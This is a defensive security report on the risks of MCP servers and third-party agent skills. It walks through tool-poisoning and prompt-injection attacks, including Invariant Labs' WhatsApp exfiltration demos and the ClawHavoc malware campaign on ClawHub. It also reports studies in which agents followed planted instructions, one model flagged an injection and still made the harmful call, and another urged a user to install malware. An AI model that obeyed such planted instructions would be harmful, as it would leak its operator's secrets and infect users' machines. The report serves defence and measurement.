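# Securing MCP integrations and third-party agent skills: the minimum an organisation should do

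## What are MCP servers and agent skills, and what do they let an agent do?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching files, running commands or calling other software. The model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions and returns the results. MCP servers and skills are two common ways to extend what an agent can do. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools or data, such as a search over a company's support tickets. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Outsiders write many MCP servers and skills. When the operator (the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does) uses them, it lets strangers' code run and strangers' instructions guide the agent, with the operator's own access rights.

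MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard that defines how an AI application exchanges messages with the tools and data sources it uses. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Before that, connecting M applications to N tools took up to M × N custom integrations (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, so ten applications and fifty tools need 60 integrations instead of up to 500. Anthropic introduced agent skills in October 2025 and opened the format to everyone that December. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now governs both standards.

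This report uses an imaginary firm of 200 people as its example throughout. The firm's agent runs on staff laptops and has two MCP servers and one skill. The GitHub server, hosted by GitHub, lets the agent read and change the firm's code. The support-ticket server, a small open-source package that runs on each laptop, lets it search and answer customers' tickets. The skill, a third-party one from a public marketplace, gives it instructions for reading PDF invoices.

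### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer at the firm asks the agent whether customers have reported trouble logging in. The AI application contains an MCP client for each server. The client connects to the server and passes the server's tools to the model. The steps below follow the Model Context Protocol documentation (2026).

1. The client asks each server for its tools with a `tools/list` request. The server returns tool definitions: for each tool a name, a plain-language description and the format of the input it expects.
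2. The application merges the definitions from all servers into one list and makes it available in the model's context, which is the text the model has before it when it produces its next words.
3. The model matches the engineer's question against the descriptions and writes out a call, here the name of the ticket search and the word "login". The client sends this to the ticket server as a `tools/call` request.
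4. The server runs the search and returns the matching tickets. The application adds them to the context, and the model either answers the engineer or calls another tool.

The server's author, not the firm, wrote the text that the model reads in step 2, and customers wrote most of what it reads in step 4.

A person doesn't have to approve step 3 either. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled" and says that someone SHOULD always be able to refuse a call. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation, while a requirement is written as MUST.

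Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the application, and no server should be able to access another. But this separation doesn't apply to the model, which receives every server's definitions and results together. It can copy a line from a support ticket into a call to GitHub without either server having access to the other.

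The 28 July 2026 version of the specification changed how clients call servers. Previously, client and server opened with a handshake, and each later call carried a session ID that tied the client to one copy of the server (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). The new version removes both, according to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, and any copy of the server can answer it. To keep information between calls, a server returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Network requests also name the tool in a header, so that a gateway, a checkpoint between agents and MCP servers, can allow or refuse a call without parsing its contents. The release also tightened the authorization rules.

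### Local and remote servers

Where a server runs matters more to an operator than any of these details. A local server is a program on the user's machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* notes that it runs with the same privileges as the client. Unless something confines it, it can open anything the user can open, regardless of which tools it lists. The ticket server in the example offers a search and a reply function, but its process could also read the engineer's saved passwords.

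A remote server runs on its provider's machines, and the client reaches it over a network. It has no access of its own to the laptop's files, but it receives the arguments of each call and can do whatever its token permits. A token is a digital credential that gives its holder stated rights to use a service. A remote server usually exposes the firm to less risk than a local one, but the data in each call's arguments leaves the firm, and the provider can change the program without anyone at the firm installing anything.

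### What a skill contains and why its prose works

A skill needs no server, and writing one takes no programming. The Agent Skills site, which publishes the format, defines a skill as a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Agents load skills in stages, so they can have many available without filling their context. At startup, an agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md into its context and follows the instructions, which may involve opening other files or running scripts.

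Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a PDF skill much like the example firm's. To fill in a form, Claude reads SKILL.md and then a second file about forms. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the form's fields, and Claude can run it without loading either the script or the PDF into its context. This improves efficiency and repeatability, as Anthropic says, but Li and colleagues point out that the agent gets the script's output without seeing what produced it. A script that also sent copies of the firm's invoices to a stranger could return exactly the same output.

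The agent treats the prose in SKILL.md as instructions because of where it puts the text. Skill names and descriptions go into the system prompt, the instructions that an application places before the user's words. According to Li and colleagues, the agent then treats the body of the file as an extension of the system prompt, and nothing marks it as coming from an outsider.

Nothing ensures that a skill's body matches its description, either. A skill described as an invoice reader can instruct the agent to do anything the agent is able to do. Skill authors can use an optional field, `allowed-tools`, to list the tools a skill may use. Willison (2025), a software developer who read the specification when it came out, called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" and noted that it marks this field as experimental. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,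 applies the field when it authorises tool use, but Anthropic's toolkit for building agents does not read it. The same skill can therefore have different permissions in the two products.

### Where servers and skills come from

Marketplaces are public sites where people find and install skills, plugins or MCP servers. Drew's *How OpenClaw Learns New Things* describes one of them, ClawHub, where the open-source personal agent OpenClaw can look for skills on anything from summarising YouTube videos to using Google Cloud. According to Li and colleagues, the major skill marketplaces require no security review before publication. By contrast, OpenAI put every ChatGPT plugin, an earlier kind of add-on, through automated and human checks before listing it, until it shut plugins down in April 2024.

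The official MCP Registry, still in preview, is a catalogue of publicly available servers. It holds no code, only entries that record where to find each server and how to start it. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, a publisher must prove control of the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, which establishes who published the server but not what it does. The maintainers leave security scanning to the sites that host the code and to the marketplaces that draw on the registry. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam when they find it, but they do not remove servers for having security vulnerabilities.

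A private registry lists only what its operator has approved. The official registry does not accept servers on private networks, and its maintainers recommend that organisations host their own registry for those. The Model Context Protocol's launch post (2025) described private registries that could draw their data from the official one, for use inside companies with strict security requirements. A private registry can offer the same interface as the official one, so AI applications that support the interface can read either. It can also add its own data to each entry, and the Model Context Protocol guide gives security scan results as an example.

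Servers and skills can now also be packaged together in a plugin. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) describes one format for this, Agent Plugins 1.0, developed by representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel. An employee who installs a plugin for its instructions may also be adding a server.

All of this is widely used. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly. Anthropic's figures for Claude's directory are closer to actual use. The directory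 lists over 950 servers, which millions of people use every day.

The numbers for skills are rougher. Li and colleagues put the number of skill packages in community marketplaces in the hundreds of thousands, and in June 2026 the Agent Skills site listed 37 products that could load skills. ClawHub claimed to have more than 52,700 skills and plugins at about that time, according to its blurb as reproduced on hunted.space's *ClawHub* page.

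### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows instructions in text it was given as data. Anyone who can open a support ticket at the example firm can include a request addressed to its agent, and the agent may carry it out.

Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers reliably fixed with parameterised queries. These send the command and the user's values separately, so a value can never become part of the command. Li and colleagues use this comparison to show that agents lack such a separation. A language model receives the system prompt, the engineer's question, the tool definitions and the ticket as one run of text, and has to infer from wording, position and labels which parts to obey. Developers train models to give a tool's output less authority than a user's request. This helps but doesn't guarantee that the model will behave that way, and an attacker can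 keep trying wordings until one works. Li and colleagues also cite tests in which different models responded differently to identical attacks carried by skills.

Prompt injection is even harder to detect in skills. A filter might catch a command to the agent in a customer's ticket because it is out of place there. A skill consists of commands, so the check has to be whether the operator would want them followed. Tool definitions fall somewhere in between, since the model needs their guidance on when to use a tool. Prompt injection in a tool definition is called tool poisoning.

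### What the protocol leaves to its implementers

MCP defines the message format but leaves most of the security around those messages to whoever builds and runs the clients and servers. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes the gaps. Authorization is optional, and the protocol has no way to exchange role-based permissions and does not require tokens to expire. Approval steps vary between products, and many implementations keep minimal logs or none. According to the protocol's own documentation, which the agency quotes, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

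The NSA wrote in May 2026, two months before the new specification closed some holes in authorization. The July specification still only recommends confirmation prompts. It also warns clients not to trust a server's notes on how its tools behave unless they trust the server. Akamai, which has an interest because it sells security products, argued before the release that the redesign leaves developers entirely responsible for building security boundaries. An application can conform to MCP whether it asks before every sensitive call and logs it or does neither, so a buyer learns very little about a product's safety from the words "Supports MCP" on its product page.

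### What the example firm's additions can reach

Suppose the firm has installed its three additions with default settings, without restricting their access. The NSA describes users granting blanket access to GitHub, which can let the tools read from and write to both private and public repositories.

| Addition | Where it runs | What its job requires | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub server | GitHub's machines | Reading and changing a few repositories | Every repository the employee's token covers, private ones included |
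| Support-ticket server | The employee's laptop | Searching and answering tickets | Every ticket its token opens, plus any file or network address open to the employee |
| Invoice skill | Instructions in the model's context, script on the laptop | Reading a PDF and returning the figures | Through its script, the same files and networks as the ticket server; through its instructions, every tool the agent has |

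The invoice skill has the narrowest task of the three but could affect the most systems. Its author has no token for GitHub or the ticket system but doesn't need one, because the agent that reads the skill's instructions can already use both.

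## How can a tool or skill turn an agent against its operator?

An outsider can turn an agent against its operator in four ways. A server or skill can contain harmful code, or it can contain harmful instructions that the model reads in a tool definition or a SKILL.md file and follows. A legitimate tool can return text in which someone else has planted instructions, and a legitimate server can have a security flaw that an attacker exploits. Each attack depends on different conditions, so a measure that blocks one can be useless against another, and attackers often combine them.

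### Harmful code

A malicious local server or skill script can do harm without involving the model. It runs with the employee's rights, so the attacker only needs someone to install it on a machine that holds something worth stealing. A fake server can act as soon as it starts, before the agent calls a tool or any approval prompt appears.

People often install servers without checking them. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found that 73% of 127 installation guides for MCP servers had readers run code directly from a GitHub address without verifying its integrity. They also warn that the main package registries for JavaScript and Python don't stop an attacker from registering a near-copy of a popular server's name. An employee who mistypes one letter may install the attacker's program.

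Some harmful code runs only when someone uses the skill that contains it. Koi (2026), a security vendor, found two skills on ClawHub that appeared to search the prediction market Polymarket as advertised. One line among hundreds gave the attacker remote control of the machine and ran only during a search. A reviewer who checked only what happened at installation would have missed it. Koi also found a supposed weather tool that sent the agent's configuration file, which can hold credentials, to an outside address.

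### Harmful instructions in a tool definition

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the idea and name of tool poisoning. The company was promoting its own product against such attacks. In the first test, its researchers connected the coding agent Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The agent followed instructions in the tool's description to read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and pass them to the server as an extra argument.

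The best-known demonstration, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), came six days later. This time the agent had two servers. A trusted one let it read and send WhatsApp messages, and a malicious one offered a random fact of the day. The fact tool's description contained instructions to send messages through the WhatsApp server to a different number and include the user's chat history. Since the model receives all servers' definitions together, it followed these instructions the next time the user asked it to send a message.

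The agent never called the fact tool, which is why several common defences would have failed:

- A log of tool calls would have shown only the trusted server at work.
- A sandbox around the malicious server would have made no difference, because the server did nothing except supply text.
- Egress filtering would have let the data out, because it left through WhatsApp, a service the user had chosen to connect.
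- Cursor did ask the user to confirm the message, but its dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and only the beginning of the text.

The malicious server also showed a harmless description at first and replaced it later, so even a user who read the description at installation would have approved it. The model reads a tool's definition when the client lists the tools, so harmful text can influence it before there is any call to approve (Trail of Bits, *Jumping the line*, 2025).

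Tool poisoning needs a connected server, a model that follows the planted text, and a tool that can reach something valuable. That tool can belong to any server the agent uses. At the example firm, a poisoned tool definition in the support-ticket server could direct the agent to read private code through the GitHub server and paste it into a reply to a customer.

Microsoft described a similar case in June 2026, as a typical attack pattern rather than a named incident. A finance team's agent uses a third-party server to check the bank details on invoices. An update to that server adds hidden instructions to a tool's description. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent attaches a summary of thirty unpaid invoices to its call to the server. The server records the summary and returns a normal answer. Every step is within the agent's permissions. Microsoft, which sells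 products for monitoring agents, recommends reviewing changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to the system prompt.

### How often tool poisoning works

MCPTox, an early benchmark summarised in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), tested 20 agent setups against 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real MCP servers. Most of the setups were vulnerable, and more capable models were often easier to exploit.

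Maloyan and Namiot tested whether MCP itself makes attacks easier. They gave three models from 2024 the same tools through MCP and through direct function calls, and ran 847 attack scenarios using several kinds of prompt injection. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with MCP and 26.4% without it. The totals may not be fully comparable, since one type of attack exists only in MCP, but the other three types also succeeded more often with MCP, by 17 to 42 percentage points. The biggest increase was in attacks that spread from one server to another. Success also rose with the number of servers, from 47.8% when the agent had a single, compromised server to 78.3% when it had five, one of them compromised.

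They then restricted the flow of data between servers and measured how much useful work the agent could still do.

| Data passing between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed, as MCP does by default | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees each time | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The result in the middle row depends on users reading every prompt carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot warn that many may click "Allow" out of habit. Just telling the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation reduced attack success from 61.3% to 47.2%. An operator can get some of the benefit of strict separation by splitting servers between agents, but it then loses the tasks that need servers held by different agents.

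Some newer models are much more resistant to these attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in July 2026 (*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 2026). Both work at Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. They tested each model with eleven frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents, and also without a framework. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid runs overall, but the rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 12.4%.

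In these figures, a run counted as a success only if the agent issued a harmful call or the researchers' stand-in for the attacker's server received a request. That server received the planted secret in 255 of the 2,113 successful runs. In most of the others, it could not have received the secret because the tool that the agent called only recorded the call.

Capability alone doesn't explain the differences between models. Fewer than 2% of the attacks succeeded against each of Anthropic's three newest models in the test, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% against two from its previous generation. Mistral's newer model did worse than its older one, with 43.7% of the attacks succeeding against Large 3, twice the rate for Large 2.

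A low failure rate in this test is good evidence that a model resists known attacks, but weaker evidence that it resists new ones. The scenarios came from published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data, and attackers can write others. A model may also recognise an attack without refusing it. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those runs it identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

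None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool definitions for harmful instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about this and related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks, replied that it was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft replied that its AutoGen documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Whoever connects a server therefore has to check it. A simple text scanner can do only part of this checking, and the one Shaikh and Montaruli built caught 20 of their 45 scenarios.

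### Harmful instructions in a skill: the ClawHavoc campaign

An attacker who writes a skill has an easier task, because the agent expects a skill to contain instructions. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of ClawHub, describes two malicious skills. One collected full credit card details and made purchases by itself. Another put attacker-controlled content into the agent's memory, where it could affect later tasks.

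In early 2026 attackers used ClawHub to spread malware on a large scale. Koi named the main campaign ClawHavoc. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) dates the first malicious skills to 27 January and a much larger batch to between 31 January and 2 February. One of the seven accounts it lists, hightower6eu, published 354 of the 386 skills. According to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old publish skills.

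Some of the skills were disguised as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, trading bots, YouTube summarisers, automatic updaters and connectors for Google Workspace. Others had names that misspelt the name of ClawHub's command-line tool. The main account uploaded many copies of the same skill under slightly different names, including 28 automatic updaters. By 16 February Koi had also found malicious PDF tools, so an employee at the example firm who searched ClawHub for an invoice reader could have found one.

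The documentation looked professional and claimed that the skill needed a helper program. It told Windows users to download and run the program, and gave Mac users a command to paste into the terminal, which fetched and started the malware. The skill package itself contained almost no code. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, wrote that "the malware is the workflow." When its *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examined one such skill, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool, no antivirus engine had flagged it.

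Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found skills with fake prerequisites that told the agent to download and run malware. In a related campaign studied by the security vendor Trend Micro, the agent passed the fake requirement on to the user, and a dialog box then asked for the user's password. A request that people might distrust on an unknown website can seem routine when it comes from their own assistant. According to VPN Central's *Malicious OpenClaw Skills Deploy Atomic macOS Stealer Through Fake Driver Prompts*, a summary of Trend Micro's research, GPT-4o prompted the user to install the supposedly required program, while Claude Opus 4.5 flagged it.

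In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security vendor Snyk examined 76 skills that they had confirmed as malicious. All contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. The researchers explain that the injected text prepares the agent to accept code that a person would normally reject.

On Macs, the program was an information stealer. Koi and VirusTotal identified it as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month, while OpenSourceMalware thought it was a new strain of NovaStealer. According to Koi, Atomic Stealer takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions, SSH keys and files from common folders. For a company, the SSH keys and passwords may matter most, because they can open systems the agent never used. It is unclear how many people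 lost data. The main account's skills had almost 7,000 downloads, but a download doesn't show that anyone followed the instructions, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that publishers can inflate the count.

ClawHub was slow to respond. OpenSourceMalware contacted its administrators and OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, several times before getting an answer. Most of the skills were still available when OpenSourceMalware updated its report on 3 February. That day the marketplace removed a fake version of its command-line tool, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a variant that stayed up and had nearly 100 installations. Two days later, eight of the 76 skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had confirmed as malicious were still online.

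The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported that OpenClaw began scanning all newly published skills with VirusTotal later in February. The service includes a language model that reads the whole skill, instructions as well as code. OpenClaw blocks downloads of skills flagged as malicious, leaves suspicious ones available with a warning, approves the rest automatically and repeats the scan daily. It tells users that a clean scan doesn't make a skill safe.

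### Harmful text in the results of an honest tool

An attacker may not need the operator to install anything. In a second WhatsApp experiment, Invariant Labs removed the malicious server and sent the user a message. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message, followed the instructions in it and leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder than poisoning a tool definition, and the researchers had to adapt the text to its surroundings. They suggest models may give tool results less authority than tool definitions.

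The attack requires an agent that reads text the attacker can write, has access to something valuable, and can send it out. Security researchers call this combination the lethal trifecta. The example firm's agent meets all three conditions: it reads tickets written by customers, it can open private code through the GitHub server, and it can send replies through the ticket server. Reviewing the ticket server wouldn't help, because the server would be working as its author intended.

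Skills create the same exposure when they fetch web pages, forum posts or other outside content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that about one in six ClawHub skills do this, many of them designed to be harmless. The NSA warns that planted instructions can also pass from one agent to the next when the first agent's output becomes the second's input, and it advises operators to treat even the output of approved tools as untrusted.

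### Security flaws in honest servers

MCP servers also have ordinary bugs. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes these from prompt injection but attributes both to programs not sufficiently checking the data that passes through their tools. Some known bugs let callers reach files outside the permitted folder, and others let them run commands without proving who they are. To exploit a bug, an attacker needs a vulnerable version of the server and a way to send it input. The agent can deliver that input if planted text leads it to pass an argument that the server handles unsafely.

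According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46555*, a public vulnerability database entry, versions of a WhatsApp server before 0.2.1 accepted requests without a password from any program running under the same user account. Such a program could send WhatsApp messages in the user's name and read any file the user could open. Development tools can have flaws too. The NSA cites one in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, that let attackers run their own code on the tester's machine until version 0.14.1 fixed it.

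A flaw can also undermine a restriction the operator relies on. Anthropic's Slack server had a setting that limited posts to one private channel, but Embrace The Red's *Anthropic's Slack MCP Server Vulnerable to Data Exfiltration* showed that data could still leak. A user who trusted the setting might reasonably have let the agent post without asking for approval.

### Which measures work against which route

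No single measure covers all four routes. An allow list and vetting can keep out a malicious server or skill, but they don't stop malicious instructions in a support ticket. A sandbox confines harmful code, but it doesn't block instructions that direct the agent's other tools. The table shows where each measure can help.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Measures that can stop it or limit the damage | What does little by itself |
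|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful code | Someone installs or runs it on a machine with valuable data | Allow list; vetting of all the code; pinning; sandbox; egress filtering | Approval of tool calls, since the code can run without one |
| Harmful instructions in a tool definition or SKILL.md | The model reads and follows them, and has a tool that can do harm | Allow list; vetting of the full text; pinning of the text as well as the code; least privilege; fewer servers per agent; approval prompts that show the whole call; a more resistant model | Antivirus software; a sandbox around the malicious server alone |
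| Harmful text in an honest tool's results | A place to write that the agent reads, and a way for data to get out | Least privilege; separating agents that read outsiders' text from those that hold secrets; approval of sensitive actions; egress filtering; a gateway that filters and logs calls | Allow list, vetting and pinning, since the tool is working correctly |
| A security flaw in an honest server | A vulnerable version and a way to send it input | Vetting for known flaws and active maintenance; prompt updates; authentication; sandbox; least privilege | Pinning without updates, which keeps the flaw in place |

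## How common are malicious or vulnerable skills and servers?

Most skills are not malicious. The two largest surveys to check their findings by hand confirmed that 0.16% and 0.27% of skills were malicious, although the share reached about 12% on one marketplace, ClawHub, during the ClawHavoc campaign. There is no comparable figure for MCP servers. Much higher percentages also circulate, up to 46.8% for skills, but they measure something other than confirmed malice.

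A flagged skill is one that triggered a scanner alert. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that an attacker could exploit, even if its author meant no harm. A skill is confirmed malicious only when a person or a test run has shown that it behaves harmfully.

### Confirmed malicious skills

The most careful count comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community marketplaces that index skills in public GitHub repositories. They narrowed these down in three steps:

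1. Pattern matching and a language model picked out 4,287 skills with suspicious code or instructions.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials and recorded what it did. 762 set off at least one alarm.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

That is 0.16% of the sample, and a single actor was behind more than half of them. The true number is higher. Each test run lasted at most a minute, and when the researchers rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% turned out to be attacks they had missed. At that rate, the full set of unconfirmed candidates would contain about 80 more. Another 93% of the 413 contained triggers that had not fired in time, so it is unknown what those skills would have done.

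*MalSkills* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found a similar rate in a wider collection. Its detector flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces, and reviewers confirmed 400 of those, or 0.27% of all the skills. This rate is also a minimum, because nobody reviewed the skills the detector didn't flag. ClawHub supplied 230 of the 400, although it was already scanning uploads by then.

The high rates come from ClawHub in February 2026. Koi checked all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, or 11.9%. But 335 of these belonged to one campaign, ClawHavoc. The other six made up 0.2% of the marketplace, about the same as the rates elsewhere, so the 11.9% mostly measures how many copies ClawHavoc had uploaded. By 16 February Koi's count had risen to 824, but ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen to under 8%. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a later collection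 of 703 malicious ClawHub skills, which also came mainly from a few large campaigns.

Sources sometimes misreport even these simple fractions when repeating them. *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco statement that ClawHavoc planted over 800 malicious skills, "roughly 20% of the registry". That percentage is correct only if ClawHub had about 4,000 skills, as it did in early February. It probably comes from dividing a later count of malicious skills by an earlier registry total.

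### What Snyk's figures count

Snyk scanned ClawHub in the same week as Koi's first audit, and its results now circulate in several versions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined 3,984 skills for Snyk and confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious. This is far below Koi's figure, partly because they did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. The scanner raised "critical" alerts, its highest severity, for 534 skills (13.4%).

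Snyk (2026) announced the study under the headline "Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads". Both numbers refer to the 1,467 skills (36.8% of the sample) that had at least one security issue of any severity. A skill could be counted just for reading public web pages. The table in the same announcement lists prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills and hard-coded secrets, such as passwords, in 10.9%. The technical report gives 0.7% for hard-coded secrets.

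Wang and colleagues, whose own count is careful, still repeat the wrong version, writing that Snyk documented 1,467 malicious payloads in ClawHub. Snyk's later write-up, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, leads with the figure of 76.

### Vulnerable skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Agent Skills in the Wild* that 26.1% of 31,132 skills had at least one vulnerability. They collected the skills in December 2025 from the same two marketplaces that Liu, Chen and colleagues used a month later.

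False alarms explain little of the gap between 26.1% and 0.16%. On 200 skills that researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the detector's alarms were right (its precision), and it found 82.5% of the real problems (its recall). The false alarms and missed problems nearly cancel out, so correcting for both gives a rate of about 27%. The paper's own estimate of the true rate is between 23% and 30%.

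The definition of "vulnerability" explains most of this, because it covers malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, such as overly broad access to files or a dependency with no fixed version. Security testing tools had the highest rate, 67.4%, because they are designed to do dangerous things. The study found high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent" in 5.2% of skills. That is still more than thirty times the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed by running the skills, so most of those patterns probably had an innocent explanation or did nothing harmful when tested.

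### Flagged skills, and what happens when someone looks at the code around them

The highest figures come from scan results that skill marketplaces publish. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub and compared the marketplaces' results. The scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory.

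The scanners disagree about most of the skills they flag, which suggests they are detecting different things. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, and at least one of them flagged 8,402. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner, and 33 were flagged by all five.

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many alarms came from judging a skill in isolation. A skill that logs in to a remote machine looks alarming by itself, but much less so inside a project for managing remote machines. They drew a random sample of skills that two tools had both flagged as serious, and had a language model compare each one with the documentation and code of the GitHub repository it came from. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

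That is strong evidence that most flags on such skills are false alarms, but the figure is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills. It also can't be compared with ClawHub's 46.8%, because the sample excluded ClawHub, whose skills have no surrounding repository to check them against. The authors acknowledge that an attacker can write a repository to match a malicious skill. Reviewers manually checked only 18 repositories and judged them all benign, but that could easily happen even if one in ten such repositories were malicious.

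A flag's reliability also depends on the marketplace. When Wang and colleagues reviewed their detector's flags, 230 of 252 were correct on ClawHub, compared with 25 of 97 on Skills Directory.

| Survey | Where and when | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious | 157 (0.16%) |
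| Wang and colleagues | Seven marketplaces, about March 2026 | 150,108 | Confirmed malicious | 400 (0.27%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, early February 2026 | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious, with only some flags reviewed | 76 (1.9%) |
| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | 2,857 | Confirmed malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | Malicious by Koi's count | 824 (under 8%) |
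| Liu, Wang and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | 31,132 | Vulnerable, in a broad sense | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub, March 2026 | Skills with published scan results | Flagged by the marketplace's scanners | 46.8% |

The confirmed rates differ mostly because the surveys covered different registries at different times. The February surveys covered ClawHub during a malicious campaign, while Liu, Chen and colleagues did not cover ClawHub at all. Duplicates also affect the figures. Snyk counted a malicious skill again each time it was republished under a new name, and Koi's list contains many near-identical entries.

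Removed skills can raise or lower a measured rate, depending on whether the study includes them. Snyk used a historical copy of ClawHub, which still held skills that the marketplace had since taken down. Liu, Wang and colleagues had to drop 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and they suspect that malicious ones were overrepresented among them.

### MCP servers

Surveys of servers have mostly measured weaknesses and neglect. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article in The Hacker News by a researcher at the security vendor OX Security, covers 15,465 listings in five registries, which contained 5,095 distinct hostnames. Of these, 15.6% pointed to machines outside the United States. Another 0.45% ran through consumer tunnelling services, which suggests that the servers were on personal computers. A further 2.3% no longer led anywhere, including six on expired domains that anyone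 could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from any agent still set up to call the old server.

None of these figures measures how many servers are malicious. Hosting abroad may break a firm's rules on where its data can go, but it isn't evidence that a server is malicious, and a European firm may even want it. The six expired domains are the most worrying result, though they are also the smallest figure.

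*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is a census of the official MCP Registry. It covers all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026 and the source code of 14,353 of them. A pattern-based scanner reported a high-severity problem in 11.1% of the servers with source code. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's alarms by hand and found that only 56% were correct. Accuracy ranged from 93% for dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for command injection, a flaw that lets a caller run commands on the server's machine. Correcting for the accuracy of each type of alarm lowered the high-severity rate to about 7.6%. Most of the servers in that corrected figure accept network connections without authentication.

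Kraishan's census found no tool poisoning. An early study that Liu, Wang and colleagues cite had put the rate at 5.5% of servers. The census result is good evidence that openly worded attacks, like those in the published demonstrations, are rare in the official registry. But it is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because the scanner could extract tool definitions from only about a third of the code repositories and would not recognise disguised instructions.

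*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live servers instead of reading code. Of 414 servers reachable over the internet in July 2026, 47 had findings in a category called tool poisoning. These findings are not confirmed attacks and do not necessarily contradict the census, because the category also includes servers whose tools changed between two requests without notice, which a legitimate update can cause. Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers, and the three cases described in detail are programming mistakes.

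Padilla found that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant a program limited access, but a server without OAuth can still require a password-like key. Only one round of measurement counted the servers that let callers use tools without any credential, and it found 106 of 464, or 23%. Such open access endangers whoever runs the server first, and then any customer whose data passes through it.

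### What these rates say about one operator's risk

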